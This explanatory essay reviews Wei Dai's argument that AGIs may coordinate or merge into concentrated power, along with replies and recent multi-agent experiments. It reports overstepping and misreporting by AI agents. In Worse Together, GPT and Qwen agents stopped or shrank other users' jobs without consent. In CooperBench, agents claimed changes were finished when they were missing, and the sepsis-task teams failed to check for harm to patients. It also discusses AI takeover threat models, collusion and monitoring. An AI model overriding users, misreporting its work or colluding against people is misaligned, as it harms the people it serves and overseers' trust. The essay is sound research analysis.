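Even if firms would gain by merging, governments might not let them. Shah pointed out that monopolies often want to merge already and that the law stops them. He therefore worried less about companies than about governments, especially a government that gains power from AI while its citizens lose control over that government, for instance because its propaganda wins every election.

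Dai thought antitrust institutions exist partly because countries compete and oversized firms make a country less efficient. If AGI makes giant firms efficient, that competition would instead push countries to allow them. He soon added that people's fear of concentrated power also supports these institutions, and that this fear would remain. He understood the law to forbid mergers that lessen competition, which might not cover mergers between monopolies in different industries. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply, but said he would want to ask a lawyer. In the pricing example, buyers pay less after the merger, so a regulator who wanted to stop it would have to object to the firm's power rather than its prices.

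In the post, Dai went further and suggested that some countries might nationalize all their productive resources, put them under one AGI, perhaps aligned to a supreme leader, and then outcompete the rest. In the comments, he compared this with the years when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West and many Western intellectuals supported central planning. He admitted that the comparison is also a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

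Shah accepted that military competition would create such pressure, but asked what else countries compete on, since inefficient countries usually survive while inefficient companies go bankrupt. Dai suggested that countries ultimately compete for a say in how the universe turns out. Shah replied that a government would then have to think through the long-term effects of AI, consider this particular argument, and trust it enough to act. Nothing like natural selection would weed out the governments that didn't.

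Dai admitted that he had oversimplified. He now expected the competition over the universe to come last, after these implications had become obvious. Before that, he expected pressure from three sources:

- politics and markets inside countries, some of which are already authoritarian or have weak laws against economic concentration
- competition between countries for power and prestige
- direct military conflict

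Dai saw political resistance in some countries as the only obstacle to this, and he thought those countries wouldn't influence the future much if they fell far behind.

How fast open economies would fall behind matters a great deal. If a centralized economy and an open one started at the same size and grew by 5% and 3% a year, the centralized one would be about 2.6 times as large as the other after fifty years, which leaves time to react or form alliances. Shulman's paper considered economies that double within weeks. At that speed, a major advantage in productivity or growth could soon make one country far more powerful than the rest, and a large enough lead could let it disarm them. Dai's argument is much stronger if growth is that fast, but neither he nor Shah settled which case to expect.

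### Cheaper contracts between separate AIs

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that transaction costs do much to shape how people organize production. Using a market means finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that others honor them. A firm does a job itself only when that is cheaper than paying an outsider. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents could do all these market tasks at very low cost, and they expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy.

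This counts against Dai's conclusion, because he mainly considered how AI lowers costs inside the firm. Suppose a job costs $10 to coordinate inside a company and $14 to buy from outside. If AI cuts the inside cost to $1 and the outside cost stays at $14, the company will take on much more work itself. But if the outside cost also falls, to 50 cents, the company will buy the job from outside. If it falls only to $1.20, the advantage of doing the work inside still shrinks from $4 to 20 cents, and another small consideration could outweigh it.

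The two monopolies can also get most of what they want from a contract. The supplier could charge a fixed fee and nothing per unit. The assembler would then have the same pricing problem as the merged firm, so it would set the price at 50. Any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 leaves both firms better off than before, and buyers gain as much as they would from a merger.

But both firms need to know the demand to agree on the fee, and the assembler benefits if the supplier thinks demand is weak. Copies of one AGI would tell each other the truth, but AI agents with different owners might not. Shahidi and colleagues expect that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices. Dai's argument therefore applies more narrowly. Merging still helps wherever private information is valuable and hard to verify, but it may hardly matter for routine purchases.

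Contracts may also stay expensive because someone profits from the expense. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild warns that large platforms could restrict how outside agents communicate with their services, making it hard for customers to leave. That would concentrate power even if many separate AIs could do the work equally well.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, come closer to Dai's conclusion, and their argument bears on Shah's worry about communication. Friedrich Hayek had argued that central planning fails because nobody can collect all the knowledge scattered through an economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can write down local know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and can process far more of it. Headquarters would then have less need to leave decisions to the people on the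 spot. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though they also discuss conditions that could favor decentralization. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that the possibility of centralization is worth highlighting.

If they are right, AI makes a large plan easier to understand and reduces the losses from conflicting aims, which weakens two of the main limits on firm size. But larger firms are still far from one firm that owns everything. Shahidi and colleagues leave superintelligence out of their analysis, and Rock and Talamàs (2025) treat the structure of firms under transformative AI as an open question.

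### CAIS after foundation models

Drexler pictured specialized systems for specialized jobs. Since then, developers have come to rely on *foundation models*, large models that they train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. More than four years later, one reader of his work illustrated how this changes the economics. If automating each job separately costs $1 trillion, ten jobs cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first job still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost only $1.009 trillion.

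Specialized services still make sense in this picture, because a smaller model that does one job is cheaper to run. But few firms can afford to train a general model, and many services will be derived from the same few general models and share any faults those have. Shahidi and colleagues similarly expect that if providers of AI agents need to own a foundation model to succeed, their industry will become about as concentrated as the foundation model market.

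This kind of concentration differs from the one Dai described. A thousand companies can rent copies of the same model and give them conflicting instructions, so the copies don't form a single organization with shared aims. The supplier profits from all the copies but would control them only if it could override its customers' instructions.

Drexler reviewed his model in 2023 and thought the abstract picture had held up well, though language models were unlike anything he had expected. He conceded that they weaken his claim that an AGI would be much more complex than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. These concessions bring him closer to Dai's side of the January 2019 exchange, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable.

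In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that intelligence is a resource, not an entity, and notes that systems with many components have become dominant. He proposes organizing AI the way people organize big projects. Competing AI systems would draft plans, and people would choose among the plans with AI advice. Other systems would then carry out limited tasks while monitors watch for problems. He thinks collusion is unlikely where components have opposing roles, such as proposing and criticizing.

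He also argues that growth could ease the pressure from rivalry. If AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, winning a bigger share would matter less than making sure the growth happens. On a logarithmic scale of value, thousandfold growth adds about 6.9, while raising one's share from 50% to 90% adds about 0.6. But he accepts that abundance doesn't protect anyone from a rival who turns those resources into weapons, so his proposal also needs effective defenses and ways to verify what others are doing. Without these, Dai's argument about military competition still applies.

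According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler doesn't sufficiently explore when people might still want agents or how economic concentration will evolve. Dai had challenged the services model on the same two points in 2019.

In October 2025, Dai returned to the subject in *Wei Dai’s Shortform*, writing that AGI, or the economy that follows it, may inherently favor concentrated power, and that this problem might have no good solution. He listed it with AI welfare and AI-powered manipulation as problems that could remain even if no AI takes over. He thought that at least one of them probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. A commenter replied that even decades might not be enough for problems people have already worked on for centuries, such as the principal-agent problem.

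## Selection, history and experiments: do AIs coordinate better than people?

Dai's conclusions about law, safety methods and giant firms all depend on AIs coordinating much better than people do. Robin Hanson, whose proposal the 2019 post criticized, commented on the post that this claim seemed to him "implausible on its face". He said he was open to argument but would stay skeptical until he heard a good one.

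Hanson had already explained some of his doubts in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a response to Carl Shulman's paper on emulated human brains. Shulman expected related emulations to form "superorganisms", groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson agreed that shared values help, but remarked that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, a point that later gave Dai pause. He also doubted that values would stay matched in a large system. As its parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. He argued that among both species and human organizations, the winners often share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. For example, a brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more than a nation.

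Shulman proposed countering drift by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. Hanson thought this would slow innovation, because there might be no easy way to combine what the copies had learned at different jobs. He accepted that workers who do the same range of tasks might all be copies of one emulation and coordinate a bit better as a result, but he saw no reason for that to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

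### What competition rewards

Dai answered Hanson with a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging utility functions. AI designers, or later competition among AIs, can explore a much larger range of possible minds than biological evolution could. Some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than people, and designers will look for them because coordinating well is a significant competitive advantage. Dai allowed that designers might have to give up this ability for something else they valued, but he didn't expect that without a specific reason, and he thought such a tradeoff would become less likely as the search went on.

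In his response to Shulman, Hanson argues that evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing human minds further in that direction would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. This is a fair point about emulations, which start out as human minds, but it applies less to AIs that don't.

A commenter who was summarizing Dai's post for a newsletter questioned whether competition rewards cooperation, since selection favors organisms that can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without giving up their own resources. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure that it is mutual, and that he didn't expect one-sided generosity to spread.

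The prisoner's dilemma shows how much that mechanism matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. With common payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suppose a share x of a large population always cooperates and the rest never do. A cooperator then averages 3x and a defector averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors always earn more, so if successful types spread, cooperation dies out.

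We can replace the cooperators with AIs that cooperate only with partners they take to be their own kind. They always recognize each other, but a defector fools them with probability q. These conditional cooperators average 3x + (1 − x)(1 − q), while defectors average 1 + 4qx. The cooperators do better when x is greater than q/(2 − 3q).

| Chance that a defector fools a cooperator | Share of cooperators above which they spread |
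| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | about 6% |
| 0.3 | about 27% |
| 0.5 or more | they never spread |

So Dai's answer works only if AIs can usually spot cheats. Even then, it doesn't fully support his conclusion about centralization, because the cooperators in this example do well as separate agents with separate goals. The cooperators might also recognize only other AIs as their own kind, which would leave people outside the group.

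### Colonizers who fought each other

In a comment under Dai's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered some historical analogies for being outside such a group. He imagined a tiger that attacks one small human and can't understand why the whole band risks death to fight back. Hunter-gatherers who raid a farming village are just as baffled when thousands of farmers pay for an army to punish them. European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided up much of the world between them more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo pictured a Native American who reasons as Hanson does, expects to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among the Europeans, and is disastrously wrong. He expected something similar from AIs, which might compete furiously and still cut people out of whatever deal they reach.

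Someone replied that these groups all coordinated against outsiders but never made peace among themselves. This may be because better-coordinated groups live in a bigger and more complicated world, which makes their own coordination problems harder. Kokotajlo wondered whether the remaining conflicts at least become gentler as coordination improves, though he was much less confident about that trend.

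The analogies support Dai's warning about law, and suggest that the warning doesn't depend on his premise about merging. The colonial powers had treaties with one another and took other people's land without merging. But this history doesn't support the idea that better coordination ends in a single power.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looks at some of these conquests in more detail. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo also describes smallpox killing many people on all sides, so coordination doesn't fully explain the result. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

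The outsiders lost in those cases. Siam stayed independent while Britain and France colonized its neighbors, partly because it was useful to both as a buffer. A weak party can sometimes survive between rivals, but only as long as they remain rivals. If AIs merged, people would therefore be worse off, even if the AIs could already do them great harm without merging.

### Will there be time to respond?

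Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, agreed that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people. But he expected this ability to improve gradually. Power would then also concentrate gradually, so people could see the harms before they became extreme and pull back if they were too serious. He thought people would probably hand over control to AIs when AIs coordinated only modestly better than humans. People would therefore not have to solve the problem of a perfectly unified coalition of AIs while they were still in charge.

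Barnett also defended a view of law close to Hanson's. Agents with different values and unequal power tend to develop law, compromise and trade, because even the powerful usually lose less this way than they would in a war. A group whose members coordinate better with each other than with outsiders doesn't necessarily make this system collapse.

Gradual improvement doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent, as somebody objected, but Barnett's point was about timing. A more serious difficulty is that a gradual change in ability can have sudden effects. Suppose a hundred AIs would each gain 5 units from merging, and the cost of merging starts at 10 units each and falls by 1 a year. None of them would benefit from merging during the first five years, but all of them would by the end of the sixth. Real AIs would have different gains and costs, which would spread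 the mergers out, though probably less so if most were copies of a few models.

Pulling back might also be hard, given the competition between companies and countries that Dai described. If people have already handed over control by the time AIs coordinate very well, people will have to live with the results without the power to change them. Barnett's argument is a good reason not to expect a singleton overnight, but it offers less reassurance about the eventual outcome.

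### Copies with the same goal

Researchers have recently begun to measure how well AI agents work together. Their experiments mostly compare teams of agents with a single agent, not with teams of people, and they don't involve merging in Dai's sense.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, come close to testing Hanson's remark about matching values, because every agent in a team ran on the same model and worked toward the same stated goals. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent built it, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had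 sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

Teams missed more sick patients than single agents did, and a more capable model didn't reliably make a better team. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

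Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Differences in these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although this explanation worked less well for the news task. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone helped most reliably. All five models were Anthropic's, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, labeled the behaviors in the transcripts.

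Like the copies of one AGI that staff the company Dai pictures, these agents had no conflicting aims. They still failed, because each kept to its own part of the job. Hanson was right that shared values aren't enough, but the remedy took little effort, and a company of copies could easily adopt it.

### Agents with different users

People will often want their own agents, which brings back the conflicts of interest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served them all. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get fixes tested and accepted before a software release. A third was a fully booked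 clinic that had to fit in urgent patients.

The table gives results for two Claude models in teams whose agents could message each other. The scores for the computing budget and the software release are the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic score is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
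| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

Larger teams often stalled. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were less passive, and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between about four and seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, which suggests that an agent can sometimes improve the group's result by overriding the others instead of reaching an agreement. Dai's account of voluntary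 merging leaves this route to centralization out. (A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's.)

These results support one part of Dai's argument, that a single agent can do better than many. They don't show that AIs would easily reach that arrangement by themselves, since the researchers supplied the coordinator. In some settings, simple rules worked as well as a coordinator. Opus 5's clinic teams rose to 95.3% after the researchers told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. This shows that agents can stay separate, keep serving different people, and avoid most of the loss. It doesn't show that teams are better than a coordinator, because the coordinator wasn't given these instructions.

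### Adding more agents

Other studies confirm that current agents perform much worse when they have to coordinate, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the task. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

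Letting the agents talk to each other reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't significantly raise their success rate. Agents would agree on who edited which lines but fail to discuss what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% to agents that didn't keep their commitments. One agent promised a change and later reported it finished, but the change was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't check because each agent worked in a separate copy of the software.

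Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with equal computing budgets. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents, and that a structured division of roles can limit the overhead. Large teams can work very well on the right problem. Paliskara and colleagues point out that OpenAI used many agents to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

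Some of these failures are weak evidence about the AIs Dai had in mind. In the personal assistant setting, an agent often placed the order before its partner's message reached it. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply reran them. A better messaging system would solve much of that problem without any advance in AI. Training may also explain some of the failures. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a stranger but makes it harder to work with a partner whose work they can't see. Developers could train for teamwork instead, and Dai's selection argument implies that they will.

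Broken promises are more relevant to Dai's claim, because more intelligence doesn't obviously prevent them. A smarter agent may keep its word more reliably, but it can also lie better. Dai's answer was that AIs could check each other in ways people can't, but the agents in *CooperBench* had no way to do this.

### Agents that read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests LLM agents in games where each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program can therefore make its cooperation conditional on the other's.

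They first tested whether language models could understand such code. The models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when revealing names in the programs were hidden, and 84% when nearly every name was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. All the models tested are now old, so current ones can probably do better.

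Agents built on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs that played against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. After each of ten rounds, an agent could study its opponent's code and rewrite its own. The deceptive agents tried tricks that the others rarely used but didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

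The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round, then relied more on the opponent's past behavior. This suggests that much of their cooperation came from ordinary reciprocity, as it does among people who deal with each other repeatedly. Two AIs that merge would have no later rounds in which to reciprocate, so they would depend much more on what they could learn from the code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection, letting each type of agent become more common when it earned more than average. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting colored coins on a grid, agents that maximized their own payoff took over completely. So selection didn't always favor cooperators, even in two-player games where the agents could read each other's full programs. The agents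 also had an easier task than Dai's AIs would. They had to understand a short program that would play ten rounds, whereas an AI considering a merger would have to understand the other AI, or the successor they built together.
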